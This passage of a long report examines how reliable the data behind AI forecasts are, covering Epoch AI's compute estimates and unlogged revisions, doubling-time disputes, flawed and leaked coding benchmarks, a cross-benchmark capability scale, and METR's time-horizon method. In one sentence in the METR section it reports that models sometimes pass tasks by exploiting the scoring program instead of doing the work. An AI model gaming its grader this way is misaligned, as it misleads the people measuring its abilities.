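Recent models, by contrast, are well known in the field, but their developers no longer disclose how much compute they used. Costa found no compute estimate for any of the closed 2026 models in the audit described earlier. Epoch AI's totals show that its database gained 494 models but only 50 compute figures between Malik's count in March 2026 and November. Part of this gap is due to delay, because staff often add a model first and calculate its compute later, according to Epoch AI's *Database updates* page.

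As of September 2026, the largest known training run was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 was released in July 2025, and if training compute had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run by September 2026 would have used over six times as much. Either growth slowed or someone did a larger run without disclosing it, and the database can't show which. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* page, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for the top five language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Growth at that rate takes 5.7 years to reach 10,000-fold, which suggests that the measured trend effectively ends in late 2025.

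The evidence behind existing estimates is often poor. Some come from leaks, benchmark scores or partial information about hardware. Others start from a developer's statement that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data points.

Deciding what a single compute figure should include is also getting harder. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop it if experiments are counted. Epoch AI's figures cover only the final training run, and its documentation is unclear about whether they include the later stages of training, known as post-training. One page lists fine-tuning compute in a separate column, while another includes it in training compute. Malik found a separate figure for post-training in one of 3,237 records.

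Information about hardware can partly make up for this. OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its total computing capacity over several years, and Epoch AI estimates from those figures that OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. A company's largest training run can grow faster than its total capacity only if the run uses a growing share of that capacity or lasts longer, and neither can go on for long. If other developers' capacity grows at a similar rate, fivefold annual growth in training runs will eventually have to slow. But capacity figures are of little help in estimating how much compute any particular model used.

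### Corrections that leave no trace

METR logs its corrections next to its results. Epoch AI's *Changelog* page, by contrast, lists no changes to compute values. Its three entries, from June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025, cover the documentation, the layout of the table and a formula for electrical power.

Epoch AI has a system for finding mistakes. Under its 2024 guide, anyone on the team who doubts a value explains why in a comment on the cell and supplies a better number if they can. If nobody can supply one, the entry gets the status "Wrong", which removes it from the notable models. The database manager is supposed to arrange spot checks, and reviewers look closely at work from new contributors, but they don't have to repeat every calculation.

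The reviewers' checklist includes whether a model used much more or less compute than others from the same year. This is a good way to catch a misplaced decimal point, but an error that fits the trend is more likely to survive because values close to the trend get less scrutiny. Guesses about missing hardware details can have a similar effect, because staff sometimes base them on what was typical for a given year.

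The lack of a public log matters because some values have changed greatly. Earlier copies of the data listed 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. The table published with the training-cluster analysis lists 6.5 × 10²⁰, about 500 times less. Over the same revisions, the value for AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, fell by a factor of more than 300, while the value for DeepStack, a poker program, rose almost 100,000-fold. Most other entries from those years changed by less than a factor of three.

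Changes this large probably reflect different ideas of what to count. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, and producing those games took far more computation than training the network on them. If the old figure included the games and the new one doesn't, both could be correct. But the new figure is lower than the one for AlphaGo Lee, an earlier and weaker program, which suggests that Epoch AI hasn't applied the same definition to all the AlphaGo programs.

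The 2024 guide mentions an automatic monthly backup of the whole table. If Epoch AI published those backups, outsiders could see when each value changed and by how much.

### Three doubling times

In 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of about six months since 2010 and about 20 months before that. Epoch AI's current figure for frontier language models since 2020 is 5.2 months. Its 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold growth a year, or doubling times of 6.0 to 4.6 months.

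The difference between doubling times of 3.4 and six months has two main sources, which a rough refit can separate. OpenAI's chart labels 15 models, starting with AlexNet and Dropout in 2012 and ending with AlphaZero in December 2017. Epoch AI's table has values for 14 of them, and a line fitted to those values gives a doubling time of 4.6 months. Restoring the old values for just AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero lowers it to 3.4 months.

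The exact match with OpenAI's result is partly luck, because OpenAI made its own estimates and the database has several versions of some models. With a smaller version of Dropout, for example, the two results are 4.0 and 3.1 months. Still, the refit suggests that a little under half of the difference between OpenAI's result and that of Sevilla and colleagues comes from how much compute the two game-playing programs used. The rest, about a month and a half, comes from the choice of models and period.

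The choice of period can have an even larger effect. The following figures compare pairs of models that were among the largest of their time, using values from the same table.

| From | To | Growth in compute | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | GNMT (Google's translation system), 2016 | 14,000-fold | 3.5 months |
| GNMT, 2016 | GPT-3, 2020 | 47-fold | 7.9 months |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Grok 4, 2025 | 1,600-fold | 5.8 months |
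| AlexNet, 2012 | Grok 4, 2025 | 1.1 billion-fold | 5.1 months |
| SB-LM, 2007 | GPT-3, 2020 | 220,000-fold | 8.7 months |

Growth between two points is a crude measure, but the pattern helps explain OpenAI's result. Training compute grew unusually fast from 2012 to 2016 because researchers had only just begun to train neural networks on large numbers of graphics chips. OpenAI measured that burst accurately enough, apart from the two game-playing programs, but the rate didn't last. The last row starts the series with SB-LM, which used more compute than AlexNet but had much less influence on later research.

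Forecasters have to choose which models to count as frontier models, because there is no single correct list. The *Data Dictionary* of an independent project that analyses Epoch AI's data uses three rules and comments that "there is no neutral definition." One rule takes the ten largest models of the preceding year, another takes each company's largest model in each calendar year, and the third takes every model above 10²³ FLOP. The third would be a poor basis for a growth rate because its fixed threshold excludes nearly all early models.

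Recent estimates of growth in training compute agree fairly well across different selections of models. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* page put growth for all notable models since 2010 at 4.4-fold a year, a doubling time of 5.6 months, which is close to the figure for frontier language models since 2020. This agreement is reassuring, but the two estimates share many entries, so errors in those entries affect both.

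### How much less compute newer methods need

Training compute does not reflect how well the developers used it, so forecasters also estimate algorithmic efficiency, which is how much less compute a newer method needs to get the same result. They often multiply the two to get "effective compute", because doubling either should improve a model's performance by about the same amount.

Researchers have to infer algorithmic efficiency from published results. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) took AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as a fixed target and looked for the later model that reached it with the least compute. By 2019, training to that level took 44 times less compute than in 2012, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. A doubling every two years, as in the usual version of Moore's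 law, would have produced about an elevenfold gain over the same seven years.

The calculation is a ratio:

efficiency gain = compute of the old model ÷ compute of the new model

If an analyst overestimates both models' compute by the same factor, the error cancels out, but an error in only one changes the estimated gain by that factor. If AlexNet's true compute was a third of the value used, which is within the range Epoch AI allows for a "Confident" entry, the gain would be 15-fold and the doubling time about 22 months. If it was three times the value used, the gain would be 132-fold and the doubling time about 12 months. AlexNet's design is public, so an error that large is unlikely here, but many other models are less well documented.

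The same threefold error would distort the compute trend far less, because it amounts to about 1.6 of the 30 doublings between AlexNet and Grok 4. Correcting it would change the 5.1-month doubling time by less than two weeks. Efficiency has grown much less than compute over the years studied, so data accurate enough to estimate a compute trend can be too rough to estimate an efficiency trend.

Hernandez and Brown measured one task at one level of accuracy. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to text. Language models seldom have exactly equal scores, so the researchers fitted an equation to more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, WikiText and Penn Treebank. In the equation, a model predicts text better when it has more parameters or more training data, and each passing year has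 the same effect as a further increase in both. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

That interval is wide because compute and calendar time rose together. Newer models were usually also larger, so the equation has to decide how much of each improvement to credit to size and how much to better methods. An error in the growth of compute shifts the balance between them. Suppose that performance improved as fast as if effective compute had grown 15-fold a year:

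| Assumed growth in training compute | Growth left over for algorithms | Doubling time of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year | 3.75-fold | 6.3 months |
| 5-fold a year | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| 6-fold a year | 2.5-fold | 9.1 months |

The 15-fold figure is invented, but the three rates for compute are Epoch AI's central estimate and the ends of its 90% interval. If the compute estimate is too high, the efficiency estimate will usually be too low, and the two errors partly cancel when the estimates are multiplied. Forecasters who take the two rates from separate sources can easily miss this link, and if they treat the errors as independent, they will overstate the uncertainty in effective compute. But the errors don't cancel in a forecast that changes only one of the rates, for example by assuming that compute growth will slow after 2030 while algorithms keep improving.

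A more basic problem is that a method's advantage may depend on how much compute the developer has. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce a 22,000-fold efficiency gain taken from the work of Ho and colleagues. They removed important innovations one at a time from small models and measured the loss in efficiency. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated from other research that the rest added less than another tenfold.

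They then compared Transformers with the older LSTM networks at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. By extrapolating that result to large models, they accounted for a gain of about 6,900-fold, most of it from the switch to Transformers. Over 11 years, a gain of that size lengthens the doubling time only from about nine months to ten. Because the Transformer's advantage depends on scale, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress. Someone training a small model gained much less from the same inventions than a company with a large cluster, and if compute growth slowed, measured efficiency gains might slow too.

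If efficiency depends on scale, errors in compute can also distort estimates of algorithmic progress, because an analyst has to know roughly how large a training run was to work out how much a new method helped. For closed models, that size is often inferred from benchmark scores. Epoch AI's method compares these models with others of known compute, and for the leading language models of 2024, the comparison models were at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. If a company reaches a high score through a better algorithm, the method overestimates the model's compute, and the data don't show the algorithmic improvement. Epoch AI tells users to leave these estimates out of any study of how compute relates to benchmark scores, and labels them in the database so that users can filter them out.

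## Benchmark scores collected over the years

Benchmark scores seem more reliable than estimates of training compute, because they count correct answers to a fixed set of questions and anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. But most benchmarks are informative for only a few years. Many are too hard for current models at first, and before long the best models answer nearly every question correctly. A chart that spans decades therefore has to combine many benchmarks, and the people who ran them rarely used the same methods.

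Researchers report scores in papers, benchmark creators keep leaderboards, and AI companies announce results when they release a model. People making long-run charts usually collect these figures without rerunning any tests. For several years the easiest place to find them was Papers with Code, a website that ranked published results by task. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) used data from the site, but the tasks and metrics first needed extensive sorting by hand. The resulting curves had very different shapes. Scores kept rising on the photograph benchmark ImageNet and levelled off on the video benchmark UCF101. Scores on the PROTEINS benchmark stagnated before suddenly jumping, so a forecast that extended the line from just before the jump would have been badly wrong.

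Companies also choose which scores to announce. Epoch AI, which keeps its own collection of benchmark scores, acknowledges that developers may pick flattering results. To reduce this bias, it runs some benchmarks itself and takes other scores from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results.

### The human line at zero

The most widely reproduced long-run chart compares AI with human performance. It first appeared in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a platform where people write questions meant to make AI models fail. Kiela and three co-authors added newer benchmarks in a 2023 blog post, Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*. The version many readers know is Our World in Data's *Test scores of the AI relative to human performance* (2024), which covers 12 benchmarks from 1998 to 2023. Its dataset carries the title of the 2021 paper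 but cites the 2023 post. Some of the data is not in the paper, because benchmarks such as BIG-Bench Hard did not exist when it was published.

Contextual AI gives the formula that puts the benchmarks on one scale:

scaled score = (score − human score) ÷ |starting score − human score|

The starting score is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Every line therefore starts at −1 and reaches zero when AI matches the human score. Our World in Data multiplies the values by 100.

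MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, shows how much a model's standing relative to humans depends on the human score used. In the original MMLU paper, the best model scored 48.9% and expert performance was put at 89.8%, a gap of 40.9 points. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, which converts to (86.4 − 89.8) ÷ 40.9, or −0.08, slightly below human level. If the expert figure had been 85%, GPT-4 would have been above human level.

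Contextual AI found many of the AI results through Papers with Code, but its post gives no sources for the human scores, which have to be traced through the research on each benchmark. For MMLU, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues calculated the 89.8% from the 95th-percentile scores of real exam-takers, and made educated guesses for subjects without that data. They also tested crowd workers, who scored 34.5%. The chart can't be using that figure, because the best early model had already beaten it and the line would have started above zero.

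The usual human error rate for ImageNet, 5.1%, comes from one person. Olga Russakovsky and colleagues reported in 2015 that this person labelled 1,500 photographs after practising. They counted an answer as right if any of five guesses was correct. A second person, who practised less, mislabelled 12% of 258 photographs. AI systems beat 12% in 2013 and 5.1% in 2015, so the date at which AI "passed humans" shifts by about two years depending on which person is the baseline.

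Our World in Data also replaced the benchmarks' names with the names of abilities. MNIST, which contains only handwritten digits, became "Handwriting recognition", and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, became "Math problem-solving". These labels make the chart easier to read but suggest much broader abilities than the tests measure. Kiela and colleagues had warned about this problem. Some models scored over 90% on two standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but the same models got no more than 50% on questions that people had written to fool such models.

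Testing methods also changed. Researchers usually trained older systems on examples from the benchmark, but often gave models after GPT-3 only a few examples or none. Contextual AI notes that this made the newer curves slightly less steep, so part of the difference between old and new curves comes from the testing method.

### Wrong tests and leaked answers

Flaws in a benchmark can also change the trend in its scores. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code as it was before the fix, and its solution counts only if it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI had tried to make the tests reliable by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems.

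In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and explained its decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers had reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

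The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. The 59.4% comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If no model could solve any of those problems, scores would stop at about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. A forecaster could easily have thought AI progress was slowing when scores were instead nearing this ceiling.

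Leaked answers, by contrast, raise scores. The problems and their solutions are public, so they can end up in a model's training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, to see whether they could recall details they had not been given. All three did for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's ID, reproduced parts of the description and the exact fix.

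This test shows that leakage happened, but it doesn't measure how much leakage raised scores. A better indication is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a software feature that the problem description left out but later release notes described. The 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. Some of those successes may have been good guesses, but leakage could plausibly explain a large part of the recent gain.

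Flawed tests and leaked answers can both distort the slope of a trend, because flawed tests lower the strongest models' scores most and newer models are more likely to have trained on a benchmark's answers. METR has also derived time horizons from SWE-bench Verified, so both faults affect those estimates as well as charts of raw scores.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests accept incomplete fixes, so a score on this benchmark can be too high even if no answers have leaked.

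### Same questions, different instructions

Even with a sound answer key, a score depends on how the tester runs the test. In 2023 the AI company Hugging Face compared three programs for running MMLU. On the same questions, Meta's LLaMA-65B scored about 64% with two of them and 49% with the third. The third program compared the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each answer, while the other two compared only those for the letters A to D. On the chart of AI against people, that 15-point gap would be more than a third of the distance from the starting score to human level.

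Scores on coding benchmarks also depend on the "scaffold", the software that lets a model open files, run code and try again. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed", reports results on 484 of the 500 problems and notes that Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. If a model tested in 2025 scores lower than one tested after the upgrade, part of the difference may come from the scaffold.

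### What remains of Papers with Code

Meta, which owned Papers with Code, closed it around July 24–25, 2025, according to *Papers with Code · Shutdown record* by CodeSOTA, one of the sites intended to replace it. Coursera lists the collection as containing more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards. The closure removed the maintained leaderboards and the public interface that let other programs retrieve the data.

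The historical scores from Papers with Code survive in a final public copy on GitHub, which has files for papers, methods, datasets and results (CodeSOTA, *Papers with Code · API Reference*, 2026). Researchers can still use it to check old charts, such as the one in *ImageNet* by Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues (2023), which Our World in Data adapted from Papers with Code. But nobody updates the copy, so any errors will remain. Anyone who extends one of these charts has to take newer scores from a different collection with its own rules.

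In one attempt at a successor, Niels Rogge of Hugging Face uses AI agents to read papers and build leaderboards from them, and checks the results himself. This could cover far more papers than volunteers did, but one person can check only a small share of what the agents produce.

### Placing every model on one scale

A more ambitious way to build a long series is to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and adjust for it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Most of the researchers work at Epoch AI, and Google DeepMind funded the study.

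They assume that each model has a single capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals a benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. The slope (α) controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases past that point. The researchers fit C, D and α without using release dates, choosing the values that bring the expected scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. Adding the same amount to every C and D would leave the expected scores unchanged, so the researchers fix the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

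An invented example shows how this connects models that never took the same test:

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested |
| B | 88% | 50% |
| C | not tested | 88% |

Suppose both slopes are 1 and the old benchmark has a difficulty of 0. Model A's capability is then 0. Model B's is 2, because the formula gives 88% when C − D is 2. Model B scored 50% on the new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must also be 2, and model C's capability is 4.

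Only model B links the two ends of this series. If it had scored 92% on the old benchmark, its estimated capability would be 2.4, and model C's would rise to 4.4 even though nobody had retested model C. Real data contain many such links, and random errors in them partly cancel, but errors that affect every linking model don't. If 5% of the old benchmark's answers are wrong, a model that should score 99% will score about 94%, and its estimated capability will fall from 4.6 to 2.8. All the later estimates in the series would then be too low, and growth would look too slow.

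### The projection for 2028

Ho and colleagues found that capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67) among models that were the best available when released. That is about the gap between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65). Extending the trend gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028.

To make this number easier to interpret, they fitted a formula that converts capability into METR's time horizon:

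time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

For o3, the formula gives 108 minutes, close to METR's 110. The forecast horizon for October 2028 is 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The formula gives 17 weeks only if capability is about 4.5 and a week is counted as 168 hours. Kwa and colleagues count a month of work as 167 hours, so by their convention the projected horizon is about 17 months. A reader who takes the 17 weeks as working time will underestimate the forecast roughly fourfold.

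Ho and colleagues also checked whether companies tune their models to the benchmarks they advertise. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading companies report than on those they don't. The difference equals less than three months of progress at 0.55 units a year, and it was not statistically significant. The check can't detect leaked answers that raise scores equally on both groups of benchmarks.

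### How firmly old models connect to new ones

The main trend uses only data from 2023 onward, because few earlier models took enough of the same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tested what happens when the data change:

| Data | Capability units per year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 onward | 0.55 | 0.45–0.67 |
| 2023 onward, with random benchmarks removed | 0.54 | 0.43–0.64 |
| 2019 onward | 0.42 | 0.37–0.46 |

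Removing benchmarks at random in 100 trials hardly changes the typical result. This suggests that no single benchmark determines the recent trend, but it provides little evidence about the links to models from before 2023.

Adding about 100 earlier scores changes the result much more, lowering the projection for October 2028 to about 3.8. At this slower rate, capability would not reach 4.4 until early 2030. Ho and colleagues consider the early estimates much less reliable, which is a good reason to leave them out of the main forecast. Still, the slower trend may be partly real. In the data from 2023 onward, they found that growth roughly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Their detection method is not very dependable, though, since it also found an acceleration in 38% of simulated datasets that had none.

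For example, the longer series represents GPT-3 with text-davinci-001, a later version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. In that series, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about 1.0, although many users found the earlier step more impressive. If text-davinci-001 was better than the original GPT-3, the earlier step was larger than 0.6. Researchers could link the scores of early and later models more directly by testing the same models on both an old benchmark and its replacement, such as MMLU and MMLU-Pro.

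Epoch AI now applies the method in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which its *Overview* describes as a combination of 41 benchmarks. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, then calculates a range of plausible values for every other model. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about its ability. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, so an old model's value can change even if nobody has tested it again. Forecasters therefore have to keep a copy of the data they used if they want others to be able to check their results.

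Collections of scores can also have too few results linking them to be compared directly. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's index for internal use and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Few results link the private and public data, so Anthropic's values are not directly comparable with the public ones.

The recent trend of 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points on the ECI scale, has held up so far. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026, ten months after GPT-5, which is a slightly faster rise. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI estimates growth of 14 points a year since the September 2024 release of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It estimates 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, including earlier ones.

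That slower rate depends heavily on GPT-4, the earliest of the ten models used to estimate it. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, which is about a year and a half of progress at the slower rate. The interval for GPT-5.2, from December 2025, spans only 3.4 points, or about three months at the faster rate. Refitting the line with GPT-4 at the bottom of its interval raises the slower rate from 6.4 to 8.8 points a year, and refitting it with GPT-4 at the top lowers the rate to 4.7. Growth since September 2024 would still be at least 1.6 times as fast, and possibly three times, so the weak data on GPT-4 make the size of the acceleration uncertain but can't account for all of it.

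## METR's time-horizon measurements

METR chose the tasks for its time-horizon series, timed people doing them and ran the models on the same tasks, so the series avoids many of the problems of collected benchmark scores. METR publishes its results and analysis code, and its staff and outside researchers have reanalysed the data several times. The weakest measurements are at the two ends of the series.

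### Timing people, testing models

The first version of METR's study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), came out in March 2025 and used 170 tasks from three sets:

| Task set | Number of tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Write a script that converts data from one format to another |
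| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Solve an open-ended research engineering problem in machine learning |

SWAA stands for "software atomic actions", which are single steps in a programmer's work. HCAST covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Software scores every task, and METR keeps most of the tasks private so that AI developers don't train models on them.

To measure how long the tasks take people, METR collected more than 800 timed human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For the longer tasks, it hired professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with an average of about five years of experience. Only successful attempts count towards a task's length, and 286 of the 558 attempts at longer tasks succeeded. METR averages the successful times using the geometric mean, which suits quantities that vary by multiples (the geometric mean of one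 hour and four hours is two hours).

The contractors get the same instructions as the models and usually know nothing else about the project. Someone who already knew the code would often be faster, so METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new employee or a freelancer two hours.

The researchers tested 13 models released between 2019 and 2025, with about eight attempts per model at each task, though METR's standard is now six. Although scoring is automatic, METR's staff look for attempts in which a model passed by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work, and they change the score when they find one. The pass rates of recent models therefore depend partly on human judgement.

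### From pass rates to a horizon

For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to a task's length:

chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

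Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's model from February 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at an 80% success rate were roughly a fifth as long, which would be about ten minutes for this model. That ratio implies a β of about 0.86, and the resulting curve predicts that the model would pass 88% of five-minute tasks and 36% of 100-minute tasks.

A 50% horizon describes a model's average success across tasks of that length, not its chance of passing each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's choice of tasks at a given length can therefore affect the measured horizon more than the number of times it runs each one.

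Many tasks belong to families of similar problems, such as building crossword puzzles of different sizes. METR gives less weight to tasks in large families, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

Finally, METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. In the first version of the study, this gave a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249. Extending the line suggested that AI would become able to do month-long tasks between late 2028 and early 2031. The later version, which included OpenAI's o3, gave a doubling time of 207 days.

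METR calculates its intervals by drawing random samples of task families, then of tasks within them, then of attempts, and refitting the curve each time. This shows how much the result depends on which tasks are in the set. But the procedure treats every human completion time as exact, so the intervals leave out the error in those times, which matters at both ends of the series.

### The three oldest points

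METR's staff wrote and timed the SWAA tasks to measure the oldest models in the series, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because the longer tasks were too hard for these models. The staff wrote all the SWAA tasks before seeing any model's answers and developed the models' instructions on a separate set of tasks, so they couldn't have chosen questions that would put the old models on the trend line.

METR estimated horizons of 2 seconds for GPT-2, 9 seconds for GPT-3 and 36 seconds for GPT-3.5. GPT-2's horizon is near the bottom of the scale, because the shortest tasks take one second. Some SWAA tasks are multiple-choice, so a weak model may pass some of them by guessing, which works a quarter of the time when there are four answers.

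It is also hard to time a person on a task this short. Counting the time spent reading the question, for example, could easily double the recorded time for a two-second task. If the true horizons of all three models were twice as long as recorded, the doubling time would be about 240 days instead of 212, according to a rough calculation from the models' release dates. If they were half as long, it would be about 190 days. This range covers most of METR's published interval, although that interval doesn't allow for errors in human times.

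The stand-in models for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 could cause a similar error, because they may be better than the originals. That would raise the early end of the trend line and make progress look slower than it was. If each stand-in had twice the horizon of the original, the correct doubling time would be about 200 days.

METR also gave GPT-2 a score of zero on all the longer tasks without running it on them. This assumption looks harmless. With a two-second horizon and the β worked out above, the formula predicts that GPT-2 would pass about 5% of one-minute tasks and fewer than 1 in 500 one-hour tasks, so the zeros are close to what GPT-2's results on the short tasks would suggest. The trend also barely changed when METR removed the zeros.

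A better check on all the early data is the separate trend that Kwa and colleagues fitted to models from 2023 to 2025, using only the longer tasks. This fit uses no SWAA tasks, stand-in models or imputed zeros, yet its doubling time of 191 days is within 11% of the full trend's. Extending it back from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would give GPT-2 a horizon of about one second, compared with the measured two seconds.

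This agreement made the early data fairly unimportant for forecasts made in 2025. The agreement weakened once METR added o3, and the difference in growth rates rose to about 20%.

### Long tasks that nobody timed

By contrast, METR has too few tasks that are hard enough for the newest models. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original horizons took contractors eight hours or less. METR therefore expanded the set to 228 tasks, in a version called Time Horizon 1.1, but it still had no task longer than 30 hours.

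Long tasks are expensive to time. If four people each spend 30 hours on a task, METR has to pay for 120 hours of skilled work, and some of the four will probably fail. When nobody has attempted a task or nobody has succeeded, a METR researcher estimates its length, sometimes after consulting an expert. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks, or about 66, lack a usable measurement. METR staff timed the short SWAA tasks, so roughly four in ten of the other 162 tasks must have estimated lengths. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that the longest tasks are the most likely to have guessed times.

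In a March 2026 research note, METR measured how reliable these times are. It compared different people's successful times on the same task, and compared researchers' estimates with times contractors later recorded. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four.

Averaging several attempts gives a much more accurate task length. By the note's figures, the average of four successful attempts would be within a factor of about 1.65 of the true length 80% of the time. The tasks that decide the newest models' horizons rely on researchers' estimates, which aren't averaged in this way, so their lengths are the least certain.

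Random errors in estimated task length don't cancel out at the top of the scale, so they tend to raise the horizons of the best models and have much less effect on older ones. Suppose a set contains many tasks that really take eight hours and none that take longer. If the estimates are off by up to a factor of four, some of these tasks will be recorded as taking two hours and others as taking 32. A model that passes one of the supposed 32-hour tasks gets credit for work four times as long as it did, and the set has no real 32-hour tasks with low estimates to offset this.

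METR tried two ways to estimate the size of the effect. It first capped every task's recorded length at eight hours, because several of the tasks probably do take at least that long. This lowered recent horizons by 10–15%, but a cap can't correct overestimates below eight hours, such as a two-hour task recorded as six.

The other method is called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the unknown errors from the data, but it is easy to add more. METR multiplied the task lengths by random factors, using smaller ones for tasks that several people had completed and leaving the SWAA tasks alone. It did this 200 times at each of several noise levels and refitted the horizons. It then worked out how the horizons changed as the noise grew, and followed the relationship backwards to a dataset with no noise:

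horizon with extra noise ÷ measured horizon = e^(bλ)

In this equation, λ is the amount of added noise as a multiple of the noise already in the data, and b is the rate at which noise inflates the horizon. Removing the original noise corresponds to λ = −1, so the corrected horizon is the measured one multiplied by e^(−b). For example, if adding noise at λ = 1 raised a horizon by 43%, removing the original noise would lower it by 30%.

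For the best models the correction came to about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from zero to 60%. The correction method, SIMEX, depends on extending a curve beyond the data. It also assumes that errors are independent across tasks, so it won't detect the bias if METR's researchers tend to overestimate how long all the long tasks take.

A 30% reduction is about half a doubling, or three and a half months of progress at the original doubling time of 212 days. The correction would also make the trend slightly less steep, because older models' time horizons would change less.

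Other errors in human times have the opposite effect. METR ignores failed attempts, but the people who failed might have needed much longer than those who succeeded, so the recorded task length may be too short. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28–47%, about as much as the noise correction lowers them. The March note alone therefore doesn't show that recent horizons are too high.

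### A penalty that tilted the line

Until March 3, 2026, a mistake in METR's software affected the two ends of the series in opposite ways. The program was supposed to find the curve that best fitted a model's passes and failures, but it also subtracted a penalty proportional to β², the square of the curve's slope, which biased the fit towards shallow curves. Statisticians often use this technique, called regularisation, to stop a formula from following random variation too closely, but there was no good reason to pull the slope towards zero here.

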